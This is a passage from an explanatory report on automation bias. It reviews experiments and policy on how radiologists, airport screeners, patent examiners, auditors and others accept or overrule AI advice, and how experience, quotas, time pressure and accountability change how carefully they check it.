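Workers who saw only the system's score made more mistakes than the roughly 5 they would have made if they had always followed its score. They found 82% of the defective boards, while the system alone found 92.9%. They missed defects mainly because they overruled correct warnings, and overreliance was only a small part of the problem.

These workers had unusually good conditions for catching the system's errors. Each image came with a picture of a faultless board for comparison, and they had about ten seconds per board but typically used only five. Defects were also more common than in normal production, which may have kept the workers alert. The experiment had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether wrong scores made workers miss defects they would have found alone.

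When Senoner and colleagues repeated the experiment with 113 US radiologists and chest X-rays, the heatmaps did not help them catch errors. Radiologists with heatmaps overruled 50.8% of wrong predictions, compared with 57.7% for those without, and followed more of the correct ones. The heatmaps seem to have raised their reliance in general, which is a reason not to assume that explanations will help in every inspection task.

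### Fictional threats in airport baggage

Airport security officers look for weapons and bombs in X-ray images of bags, and nearly all the bags are harmless. People who rarely find a target tend to become less likely to report one. An airport also can't learn much about an officer's performance from real bombs, because the officer may never see one.

Many airports plant fictional threats in X-ray images of baggage, using a technique called threat image projection. Fobes and Neiderman's patent *Threat image projection system* describes two ways to do this. The software can add an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's real bag, or it can show an entirely fictional bag with a weapon inside. The screening officer sees the image during normal work and has to respond as if the threat were real.

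If the officer doesn't respond within a set time, a message appears saying they missed a projected threat, as Hofer and Schwaninger explain in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*. Messages also appear when the officer finds a projected threat or raises an alarm on a bag without one. This gives the officer regular practice and feedback, and gives the airport a detection rate. UK regulations provide for threat image projection in cabin bag screening, according to QinetiQ, the company that has supported the scheme for over 20 years.

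Projected threats are errors seeded into real work, and most of the professions covered here have no equivalent. Working officers see the test images among ordinary bags and don't know when one is coming. The main weakness is that some projected images look artificial, which may undermine the method, as Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger note in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*. An officer who learns to recognise badly inserted images of guns will have a higher detection rate without being better at finding real guns.

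Airports now also have software that automatically highlights knives and guns, and officers might stop searching bags that it leaves unmarked. In June 2025, the Swiss research centre CASRA announced that it had run an eye-tracking experiment with this type of software. *Experiment on how APIDS affect image analysis* (2025) lists the experiment's questions, including whether a threat that the software misses does harm and whether officers focus less when they use it. CASRA had not yet analysed the data, so the announcement contains no results.

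Studies of other detection tasks suggest that the harm is possible. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites research in which wrong prompts from computer-aided detection made medical readers miss cancers they had caught unaided. In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), people used a model that handles both images and language to help them look for visual defects in video games. They became less accurate when the model described defects wrongly or failed to detect them. The stakes in that experiment were much lower than in searching for bombs.

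Airports could use projected threats to measure the effect on their own officers, but only if the automatic detector left some of the threats unmarked. If it marked them all, officers could score well by checking only the marks. If it never marked any, officers might learn that an unmarked threat was always a test. The airport would also have to pool results from many officers, because an officer who sees 100 projected threats in a year, 10 of them unmarked, provides only 10 chances to observe an omission error.

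### Nuclear safety review

Some safety inspectors mostly read documents. A nuclear regulator's staff may spend months checking a plant's safety case, and AI tools can summarise it or flag missing evidence. Stein (2026) writes in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* that direct evidence of automation bias in this work is still limited because the tools are new.

Stein, of the Breakthrough Institute, a US research organisation, expects the long timescale of nuclear reviews to help in some ways and hurt in others. Reviewers have time to think, and several layers of staff may check the same submission. But over months or years they may also get used to a reliable tool and check less, and each layer may assume another has checked the tool's output. These predictions are reasonable, but they are based largely on aviation and medicine, not on findings about nuclear reviewers.

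Stein also points out that existing human factors guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the International Atomic Energy Agency covers how a regulator should evaluate automation at the plants it oversees, but not how it should use automation in its own reviews.

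## Does professional experience protect against wrong AI findings?

An experienced reviewer can recognise errors that a novice can't. For example, an auditor who has read hundreds of leases may notice when a summary leaves out something leases usually contain. But experts might still follow wrong advice if they don't look for errors. Experts who are sure of themselves might also reject good advice.

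The best comparisons of novices and veterans come from radiology. Like many inspectors, radiologists search for faults that are usually absent.

### Wrong ratings on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a simulated rating presented as an AI system's. The first 10 ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

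| Experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to RSNA, a society of radiologists.

If every incorrect rating given after wrong advice matched the AI's, the inexperienced radiologists followed about 80% of the AI's ratings, whether right or wrong. On the same assumption, the very experienced followed 82% of the right ratings and 55% of the wrong ones. Experience therefore made radiologists reject more bad advice without making them reject more good advice. But the very experienced still misrated more than half of the mammograms on which the AI was wrong.

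The experiment can't show how much of this the AI caused. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers did not compare these results with those of radiologists working without AI, who would also have misrated some of the mammograms. The effect in everyday practice could be smaller, because the run of 10 correct AI ratings encouraged trust, or larger, because the many errors that followed may have made the radiologists wary.

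In a later experiment, researchers took a real AI system's ratings of 200 mammograms and shifted 30% of them by one category (AuntMinnieEurope, *AI can mislead radiologists*, 2026). When radiologists saw the AI's rating first, the least experienced followed 41.7% of the altered ratings and the most experienced followed 30.0%. Each group had only two radiologists, so one unusual person could account for the difference.

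When the system also showed heatmaps of the areas that had influenced it, the least experienced participants followed only 20.0% of its wrong findings, fewer than the most experienced had without heatmaps. Heatmaps might therefore help more than experience. However, everyone used the heatmaps last, on their third viewing of the same mammograms, so familiarity may explain part of the improvement.

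### False alarms and missed findings

Experience seems to help most against false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, bulges in blood vessels that can burst. They examined each scan with and without a commercial AI tool, at least four weeks apart. In half of the scans, the tool had flagged something harmless.

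The AI tool wrongly flagged some harmless spots as aneurysms. When the three least experienced radiologists judged these spots without the tool, they were certain in 19 of 30 judgements that no aneurysm was present. When they saw the false flags, they were certain in only 7 of 30. The three most experienced radiologists were certain in 19 of 30 both times. The least experienced also had more to gain from the tool, which raised the share of real aneurysms they found from 69% to 100%, while the most experienced found 94% without it.

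Many of these radiologists assumed the tool's makers had designed it to miss very few aneurysms, and they worried little about any it might miss. Kim and colleagues tested the effect of false alarms but not of missed aneurysms.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested how readers handle both missed cancers and false alarms from an AI tool. Ten readers from England's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. Working alone, the readers found 71% of 14 cancers that the tool missed, but with the tool they found only 39%. They did better with the tool on 14 mammograms without cancer that it had wrongly marked, correctly clearing 39% instead of 21%.

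The readers may simply have recalled fewer women for further tests in the second round, which would produce both changes. But the tool could have caused that, if they came to treat an unmarked mammogram as probably normal. Eye-tracking showed that their gaze settled on slightly fewer points per second (0.44 compared with 0.47) when they read the missed cancers with the tool. These figures are averages over the whole image, so they can't show whether the readers overlooked the cancers or saw them and decided they were harmless. The researchers called the work a pilot study and urged caution in interpreting it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026).

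A false mark shows an expert where to look, so they can use their knowledge to dismiss it, but an unmarked cancer gives them no such prompt. If the same is true of auditors, experience will protect them better when an AI tool wrongly flags fraud than when its summary of a contract omits an obligation.

When a tool misses something, it may even impair skilled people's performance more than that of less skilled people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites a study by Povyakalo and colleagues of an older mammography aid. The aid raised the share of cancers found by the least discriminating readers by 1.6 percentage points, but lowered it by 14.5 points for the six most discriminating. Some of that fall could be chance, since people selected for unusually good results tend to do worse the next time.

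Experience with a particular tool may also have different effects from experience in the profession. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined how radiologists used AI in clinical work to find blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists disagreed with the AI much less often after an initial period, and then the rate levelled off. They also accepted its negative results more readily than its positive ones. Both patterns could be signs of automation bias, but they could also be sensible, because people learn what a tool does well and negative results are usually right when clots are rare.

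Professionals who read a case correctly can still follow a wrong AI estimate when they decide what to do. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) tested 20 doctors training in radiology. In 19.4% of the cases where they categorised an image correctly despite a wrong AI estimate, they still chose the treatment plan that fitted the estimate. A test that recorded only their reading of the image would have missed these errors.

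### West Point cadets

Training might protect people with little experience. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. All were about the same age and had attended university. They had a few seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then saw advice labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

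In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those where the advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3% and 18.2% for only the trials with wrong advice.

Cadets did not follow correct advice in 44.4% of trials, and the public did not in 45.1%. Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protected cadets from wrong advice did not make them more willing to accept correct advice.

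But these figures appear to include people who had no reason to change their answer. Five easier rounds per cadet, with AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, should give about 524 trials with advice. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include trials in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who started with the right answer and kept it would count as having rejected correct advice. The similar percentages therefore don't show that cadets and the public were equally reluctant to accept correct advice.

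The finding on wrong advice is stronger, though the reason for it is unclear. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was more familiar. The public also got only 52% of the practice rounds right, about what they would get by guessing, compared with 77% for cadets. People who are guessing have little reason to stick to their first answer. The difference in how often the two groups followed wrong advice remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores. Knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, so it is unlikely to be the main explanation.

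The cadets changed their answers more often when they read that the source had undergone extensive testing (8.5% of trials) than when they read that testing was still under way (4.6%). Whether the source was an AI or a person made little difference. But the cadets were students in their early twenties, so the experiment is better evidence about military selection and training than about long professional experience.

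### Experts doing their own kind of task

Expertise may matter more when people do work they know. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared studies that found automation bias with studies that found little or none. Among those that found it, five recruited online workers for unfamiliar tasks, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend, two tested people with relevant knowledge on tasks unlike their normal work, and three tested experts on their own kind of task. Those last three found much weaker evidence of bias. (The survey counts nine studies that found bias, although these groups add up to ten.) All four studies that found little or no bias also tested experts on their own kind of task.

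Ziadeh and Knoche think the main reason for professionals' advantage over online workers is motivation, since online workers earn more by finishing quickly. If professionals do better because they care about the result, their advantage might disappear when they check something that seems unimportant. Some of the studies that found bias also asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging present facts, so the survey can't separate the effects of motivation, knowledge and the task.

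People can also accept wrong AI findings when the work is familiar. Wrong ratings misled the radiologists while they were reading mammograms, and the Greek teachers accepted unfair marks while marking an exercise.

### Reconciling aversion with overreliance

Auditors in the bank experiment discounted sound AI advice, while radiologists followed bad AI advice. Much of this apparent conflict comes from differences between the experiments.

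| | Bank auditors | Radiologists rating mammograms | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the researchers varied | The source of the advice | Whether the advice was right | Both |
| Type of answer | A sum of money | A category | Friendly or hostile |
| View before the advice | None recorded, but they had the client's figure | None recorded | A first answer |
| Evidence of the AI's reliability | A description | Ten correct ratings in a row | A description |

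The auditors never saw plainly wrong advice, and the radiologists never saw advice labelled as human, so each group might have behaved like the other if given the other's advice. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) varied both the accuracy and the labelled source of the advice given to 138 radiologists and 127 other physicians. Each participant diagnosed eight chest X-rays, with correct advice on six and wrong advice on two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI.

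Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought an AI had produced it, but their diagnoses were just as accurate. Wrong advice made them less accurate whichever label it had. As with the Greek teachers, a lower opinion of AI did not protect them from its errors, so a survey of reviewers' opinions is a poor guide to how they use a tool.

Whether an experiment records probabilities or yes-or-no answers can also affect whether it finds overreliance. In the study by Agarwal and colleagues described earlier, which used probabilities, radiologists gave an AI too little weight. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reanalysed the data and also found that they neglected the AI's advice. But advice can change a person's yes-or-no answer even when they give it too little weight. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 40%, the AI puts it at 90%, and the best estimate from combining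 the two is 80%. If the radiologist moves only to 60%, they have underused the AI, but their answer has changed from no to yes. If the patient is healthy, an experiment that records only the yes-or-no answer will count this as overreliance.

Whether people form their own view before seeing the AI's explains less of the difference. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely more on AI when they see its recommendation first, but in the experiment with altered mammogram ratings, forming a view first gave radiologists little protection. They followed 36.1% of the wrong ratings when the AI's rating came first, and abandoned a correct first rating in 33.9% of cases when the AI's came second.

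Whether people have seen the tool fail could matter more. *Source-Dependent Deference* cites work by Madhavan and Wiegmann in which people penalised machine advisers more than human ones for the same error rate. As in the invented bank example, an auditor could learn from a tool's record to dismiss the tool or to stop checking its findings. The radiology experiments described here did not vary the tool's track record, so they can't show how much of the difference that record explains.

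Results differ even between experiments that all tested the effect of labelling advice as AI. The label made auditors give the advice less weight and made teachers defer more when the mark was too harsh, but it did not affect the accuracy of radiologists' diagnoses. Opinions of AI advice also vary. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a 2023 follow-up that used only correct advice, physicians rated AI advice more highly than human advice. There is not yet a good basis for predicting whether the label will make a tax official or a bank examiner rely more or less on the advice.

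### An experiment that could settle more of the dispute

Researchers could give the same working auditors both right and wrong advice, some from an AI and some from human colleagues, on files like those they normally check. Suppose the auditors followed 80% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice from colleagues. If they followed 60% of the AI's right advice and 30% of its wrong advice, they would be trusting the AI less whether it was right or wrong. If they followed 80% and 30%, they would be judging the AI's advice better than their colleagues' advice. Comparing novices with veterans in the same way would show whether experience changes how much auditors trust a source or how well they judge its advice.

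Researchers should make some of the wrong advice omit a problem. They should also include some files with no advice, to measure what auditors miss unaided. Some auditors should see the AI fail early, and others should see a long run of correct answers.

An experiment to test whether some auditors are consistently better at resisting wrong advice would need to give each auditor more than two pieces of it. Gaube and colleagues found that 28% of radiologists resisted both wrong suggestions and 28% gave a wrong diagnosis both times. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of resisting each suggestion, 25% would be expected in each group, so the apparent difference between careful and gullible radiologists could be mostly luck. The errors would also have to be rare, because frequent errors would make auditors suspicious. If one answer in 20 is wrong, an auditor has to check 200 files to see 10 errors,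 so the experiment would probably have to run for months alongside normal work.

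## Do quotas and time pressure increase deference?

Even an experienced reviewer has to look for an error to recognise it, and under a quota, time spent looking leaves less time for the next file. A reviewer who accepts a tool's output finishes sooner and gets the same credit as one who spends three hours confirming it. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* likewise predicts that workers will cut corners as employers ask more of them.

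By the rule given earlier, a check of *k* minutes saves time only if *qL*, the chance of an error times its cost, is more than *k*. A quota makes each minute of checking more expensive. If a minute over the allotted time costs a reviewer as much as *m* ordinary minutes, in unpaid evening work or a worse rating, the check is worthwhile only if

$$qL > mk$$

If a tool is wrong once in 10 outputs, a ten-minute check used to be worthwhile when catching an error saved more than 100 minutes. If *m* is 3, catching the error has to save more than 300. A reviewer may therefore stop checking even though they trust the tool no more than before.

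### How a higher quota uses up checking time

Suppose a reviewer spends 20 hours on each file, and a new AI tool saves 4 of them. If the quota stays the same, the reviewer has 4 hours to check the tool's work. If the organisation raises the quota by a share *g*, the hours left for checking are

$$\frac{20}{1+g} - 16$$

| Rise in quota | Time left for checking each file |
|---|---|
| None | 240 minutes |
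| 10% | 131 minutes |
| 20% | 40 minutes |
| 25% | None |

If a reviewer saves 20% of their time and the quota rises by 20%, the increase removes five-sixths of the time available for checking. With a 25% increase, a reviewer who checks anything falls behind. This assumes that the other 16 hours of work can't shrink.

### Production credits at the US patent office

*The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community* (USPTO, 2025) describes the US patent office's quota. Every application is worth two "counts", or units of credit, and examiners earn most of that credit with their first letter to the applicant. The credit is measured in hours, and an application is worth about 19 hours in the simplest technologies and about 35 in the most complex. An examiner who earns 72.7 hours of credit in 69 hours of examining has reached 105% of the goal. Extra time spent searching generally earns no credit,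 so the examiner has to make it up on another application.

Examiners get less time per application as they become more senior. The office divides the standard hours by a factor that rises with the examiner's federal pay grade, from 0.7 at GS-7 to 1.0 at GS-12 and 1.35 at GS-14. If a GS-12 examiner gets 28 hours for an application, a GS-7 examiner gets 40 and a GS-14 examiner gets about 21.

The law also presumes that a patent application meets the requirements, so an examiner who can't give a reason for rejecting it has to grant the patent.

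### What examiners did with less time

Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used promotions to estimate how having less time affects examiners' decisions. Their data covered 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 and decided by July 2012. They compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion, so the results don't simply reflect lenient examiners being more likely to reach higher grades.

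The table gives the time allowed for applications in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, and the change in the share of all applications granted.

| Grade | Hours per application | Change in grant rate since GS-7 | Same, adjusted for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | +2.8 points | +1.2 points |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | +6.4 points | +1.6 points |
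| GS-12 | 31.6 | +10.2 points | +3.2 points |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | +13.5 points | +5.0 points |
| GS-13, partial authority to sign | 25.3 | +16.1 points | +7.7 points |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | +19.0 points | +10.8 points |

Examiners granted 68% of applications overall, so even the smaller estimate is substantial. Examiners also seem to have searched less. Between GS-7 and GS-14, the share of a patent's cited documents that the examiner, rather than the applicant, had found fell by 4 percentage points from an average of about 55%. The share of rejections based on obviousness, which take especially long to prepare, fell by 4.4 points.

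Less supervision could explain part of the rise in grant rates, because examiners gain authority to sign their own decisions at the top two steps in the table. But grant rates had already risen before those steps. They also tended to fall again as examiners spent more years at the same grade, which would be unexpected if less supervision were the only cause.

It is harder to tell how many of the extra patents were mistakes. Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly, but junior examiners may reject too many applications. Owners were less likely to renew patents that examiners had granted after promotion, which suggests those patents were worth less. However, a valid patent may also not be worth renewing.

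These results show how time affects scrutiny but don't measure reliance on AI. An examiner short of time in 2010 could search less, but had no AI-ranked list to accept in place of a search. The study makes it likely that time limits were already affecting decisions before the office introduced its AI search tools. Frakes and Wasserman have since proposed giving examiners more time.

### Higher goals since October 2025

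The patent office has instead asked for more output. It changed its performance rules at the start of October 2025:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of production goal needed for a "fully successful" rating | 95% | 100% |
| "Unacceptable" rating | Below 88% | Below 90% |
| Weight of production in the overall rating | 30% | 40% |
| Weight of quality in the overall rating | 30% | 40% |
| Output factor at the highest grade, GS-15 | 1.35 | 1.45 |
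| Extra hour for considering references the applicant lists | From 10 pages of listings | From 50 references |

The office also set a limit of one hour on the interview time it credits per application, or per request to continue an examination, unless a supervisor approves more. Many patent lawyers took this as a cap on interviews, but the office said in July 2026 that second interviews were still available, according to Snell & Wilmer's *The Pendulum Swings Back* (2026).

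GS-15 examiners lose the most time. For an application with a standard allowance of 25 hours, a GS-15 examiner aiming for a "fully successful" rating used to have about 19.5 hours (25 / (1.35 × 0.95)) and now has about 17.2 hours (25 / 1.45). That is equivalent to a 13% higher quota, and in the invented example it would cut checking time from 240 minutes to about 100. Most examiners face a rise of about 5%, because only the rating threshold changed for them.

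JD Supra's *2025 USPTO Recap* notes that the office did not adjust pay to match the higher goal. *As USPTO raises production goals, examiners' quality concerns grow* (Robertson, 2025) reports that some examiners expected quality to fall. But the office increased the weights of quality and production by the same amount and told supervisors to review more work. More reviews may catch badly reasoned rejections, but a supervisor would have to repeat part of the search to find a document that both the tool and the examiner had missed.

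### Experiments on time pressure and effort

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether time pressure makes professionals follow wrong AI advice. They had 28 pathology staff estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with predictions from a working image-recognition system. Participants had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. About half of the system's predictions were very accurate, and the rest contained substantial errors.

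An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure, because direct DNA sequencing requires that proportion of tumour cells.

| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Correct first judgement changed to match wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
| Average error on all images, working alone | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
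| Average error on all images, with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Reliance on the AI's figure (0 = ignored, 1 = adopted) | 0.48 | 0.54 |

Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in about 7% of cases with or without the countdown. This is only weak evidence that time pressure makes no difference, because an experiment with so few cases could easily have missed a change of 3 or 4 percentage points. The larger errors under pressure are also uncertain, since each average is based on 19 cases that varied widely. The increase in reliance is better supported. It was statistically significant and would help to explain larger errors, because people who move further towards a wrong figure end up further from the truth.

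The 7% is a share of all the AI-assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right or the participant had been wrong from the start. So when the AI was wrong and the participant had first been right, participants switched to the wrong answer more than 7% of the time. But some might have changed their answers on a second viewing even without the AI.

The countdown in Rosbach and colleagues' study also differs from a quota. They point out that time pressure in pathology usually comes from the number of cases. Their participants couldn't use time saved on one image for another, whereas a reviewer with a quota has to keep deciding which files to spend more time on.

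The emissions-report experiment in *Bias in the Loop* is closer to that decision, although it varied the effort required instead of the time available. The researchers prepared figures for ten tables that were supposedly an AI's, and planted errors among them. Some of the 2,784 participants recruited online only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to enter the right one.

Participants who had to enter the right figure corrected the supposed AI less often and missed more of its errors. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others. Average accuracy again did not show that they caught fewer errors.

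Rejecting a tool's output often takes extra work in real reviews too. A patent examiner who doubts a search result has to search again, and an auditor who rejects a drafted finding has to write another. The researchers suggest having one group judge the outputs and another correct them, so that nobody creates work for themselves by finding a mistake.

The kind of error affected detection far more than the extra step did. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. Reviewers who respond to a quota by keeping only their quickest checks would probably still catch a mistyped number, but they would be less likely to notice a correctly copied number that isn't the one the rules require.

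A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect. The bonus may have been too small, or participants may have lacked the knowledge to do better. The participants were online workers checking ten tables, so the result is a poor guide to how professionals respond to a quota that affects their careers.

A better test would add a quota to the experiment with incomplete search lists proposed earlier. Patent examiners, with or without a list, would have different numbers of applications to finish in a fortnight. If a higher quota led both groups to miss the same number of additional documents, the cause would be ordinary haste. If the increase were larger among examiners with an incomplete list, time pressure would be increasing their deference to the tool.

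### Who keeps the saved time

AI tools can also relieve time pressure. In the pathology experiment, the countdown increased the average error by 1.7 points when participants worked alone and by 0.5 points when they had the AI. The difference between those effects could be due to chance, but the AI did reduce errors overall. A reviewer freed from the routine part of a search could spend the saved time on the hard part, such as working out what an oddly worded claim covers.

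Graham reported that Barry Schindler of the patent office expects AI agents to shorten reviews because "you can pick up the phone and have conversations" with applicants. Those conversations could settle misunderstandings that would otherwise take months of letters. But they also take time, and a year earlier the office had limited the credit examiners receive for them.

The argument holds only if reviewers keep enough of the time the tools save. The patent office seems to want to use much of that time to increase output. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Submission* (2026), USPTO says it expects AI-supported examination to help it towards "virtually eliminating" the backlog of unexamined applications. It plans to use AI to help draft and review examiners' letters, and it budgets about $239 million for overtime and production incentives. It also plans to add 542 examining positions,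 which would relieve some of the pressure, and it expects its AI tools to improve quality as well as speed.

A higher goal leaves less time for checking, whatever the reason for it. The evidence here does not prove that the office raised its goals because of AI. The office presented the 100% threshold as what "fully successful" ought to mean, and the GS-15 factor as a return to the practice before fiscal year 2020.

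There is a good case for using some of the saved time to process applications faster. According to the USPTO, its director, John Squires, said in April 2026 that shortening the wait by a week raises a US company's value by about $35,000 on average. That figure counts the benefit to applicants but not the harm to competitors when a hurried examiner grants a patent on something that isn't new.

Higher quotas may not clear the backlog. The GAO estimated that even with each examiner doing more work, the office was unlikely to reach its target before 2031 unless fewer examiners left. The examiners' union, former officials and others told the GAO that the heavier demands could contribute to departures.

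An organisation could avoid some of this trouble by measuring how long reviewers need to use a new tool and check its output properly before changing the quota. Even with enough time, reviewers may not check the output. Axios cites a March 2026 paper which found that when service workers failed to validate AI-generated content, the main reason was that nobody was paying attention to the errors.

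## Do accountability and changes to the review process reduce deference?

If reviewers miss AI errors because they aren't paying attention, organisations could hold them accountable for those errors. Reviewers who expect to justify their decisions might check more carefully, because they will need reasons that hold up under questioning. But they might also defer to the tool more, because its answer is often the safest one to cite. For example, auditors can blame the firm's approved valuation system if they accept a wrong figure from it, but not if they wrongly overrule it.

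Both predictions can be true. The safer choice depends on which mistake brings more blame, as it does for the official who has to pursue or clear a flagged family. If overruling a right answer brings four times as much blame as accepting a wrong one, the reviewer is safer accepting an answer they think is 75% likely to be wrong. Doubling the blame for both mistakes doesn't change which choice is safer, but it makes checking more worthwhile. More blame overall should therefore encourage checking, while blame that falls mainly on people who overrule the tool should encourage deference.

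People may also feel less responsible when a machine is involved. *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2022) reports this effect for racially biased decisions. Feeling less responsible could weaken the incentive to check, though it doesn't necessarily mean that people check less.

### Accountable for what, and when

An organisation can hold reviewers accountable for outcomes (whether their decisions were right) or for method (how they reached them). In a ten-month forecasting tournament, researchers randomly assigned more than a thousand people to different kinds of accountability. Forecasters accountable for outcomes became more accurate than those accountable for method, though accountability for method did more to help people share useful knowledge. Accountability for outcomes is harder to apply to reviewers because, unlike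 forecasters, they may never learn whether they were right. For example, an auditor may never find out that an AI summary left out a lawsuit.

The effect of accountability also depends on whether people learn of it before or after they decide. In an interview published by Government Executive (2017), the psychologist Philip Tetlock contrasted "preemptive self-criticism", in which people try to anticipate reasonable objections, with "post-decisional bolstering", in which they dig in and defend themselves. An inspector who learns only after signing a report that a colleague will question the findings has a reason to defend them, while one who knows before the visit can still look again at a doubtful weld.

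A 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock found that accountability generally helps most when people learn of it before deciding and don't know their audience, according to *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019). Wilkins points out that people at work usually know their audience. A tax official, for instance, may know whether a manager would prefer more penalties or fewer complaints.

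### Students and pilots in simulated flight

In 2000, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment on accountability in which students did simulated flight tasks like those in Skitka's 1998 report. The researchers held some students accountable for their overall performance, others for the accuracy of their decisions, their response time or their tracking of the moving target, and the rest for nothing.

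Students held accountable for overall performance or accuracy showed less automation bias, making fewer omission and commission errors. Students held accountable for response time or tracking did not show the same improvement.

This makes sense if people put their effort into whatever they expect someone to judge. Watching the gauges doesn't raise a student's tracking score and may lower it. Similarly, an office that holds patent examiners accountable mainly for the number of applications they finish shouldn't expect them to search more thoroughly.

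When the same research group tested airline pilots, telling them that they were accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments, and made fewer errors.

That second result is only a correlation, because the researchers did not choose which pilots felt accountable. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments, in which case making a careless pilot feel accountable might change nothing. Checking could also produce the feeling, since a pilot who has just caught a fault has good reason to report feeling responsible. The researchers found the pattern in an analysis they had not planned, which makes it more likely to be a fluke. The pilots' self-reports were also imperfect, since many wrongly remembered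 seeing cues they had expected to see.

*The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, an earlier conference paper (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), presents accountability as a way of reducing bias, but the result it summarises concerns people who "perceived themselves as accountable". A manager who makes employees accountable can't be sure that they will feel accountable.

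The pilots may have ignored the instruction because their job already made them accountable. A pilot who makes a serious mistake may lose a licence or die, so a researcher's request to explain a simulated flight adds little. Auditors and inspectors also sign their work and can lose their jobs over it. If that explains the result, the students' improvement is a poor guide to how an extra reminder would affect professionals.

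### Later tests with students

In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017), 52 undergraduates identified targets in a simulated combat task with an automated aid. The aid was right 60% of the time for some students and 80% for others. Students with the worse aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable.

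This suggests that accountable students were less likely to follow the aid's mistakes. However, the 52 students were split into four groups of only about 13, so one or two unusual people could affect the result. An aid that is wrong four times in ten would also make its users warier than a more accurate one would.

Wilkins found only two published experiments on accountability and automation, one by Skitka's group in 2000 and one by Shah and Bliss, and ran a third with 40 people. In the earlier experiments the researcher had been present as an authority figure, and Wilkins wanted to know whether accountability would matter without one. Half of the participants expected an interview after playing a computer simulation, while the other half read that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly on 3 of 11 measures, including the player's score, but not on how prepared they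 felt to justify their decisions. Participants who thought nobody was recording their game may not have tried, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of having to explain one's decisions.

### Justifying a number to a lender

Accountability can also increase reliance on an algorithm. In 2023, Aghazadeh and colleagues asked 410 people online to imagine owning a house and estimate its value. Some were deciding whether to sell it, an operating decision. Others were reporting its value on a business loan application, where a loan officer might question the figure. After their first estimate, participants received a lower one from either an estate agent or a valuation algorithm. Some also read that 90% of the adviser's estimates were within $5,000 of the sale price.

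| Adviser and purpose | Weight of advice without accuracy rate | Weight of advice with accuracy rate |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, deciding whether to sell | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Algorithm, loan application | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Estate agent, deciding whether to sell | about 0.57 | about 0.67 |
| Estate agent, loan application | 0.58 | 0.79 |

The approximate figures follow from the averages for both advisers, assuming groups of equal size.

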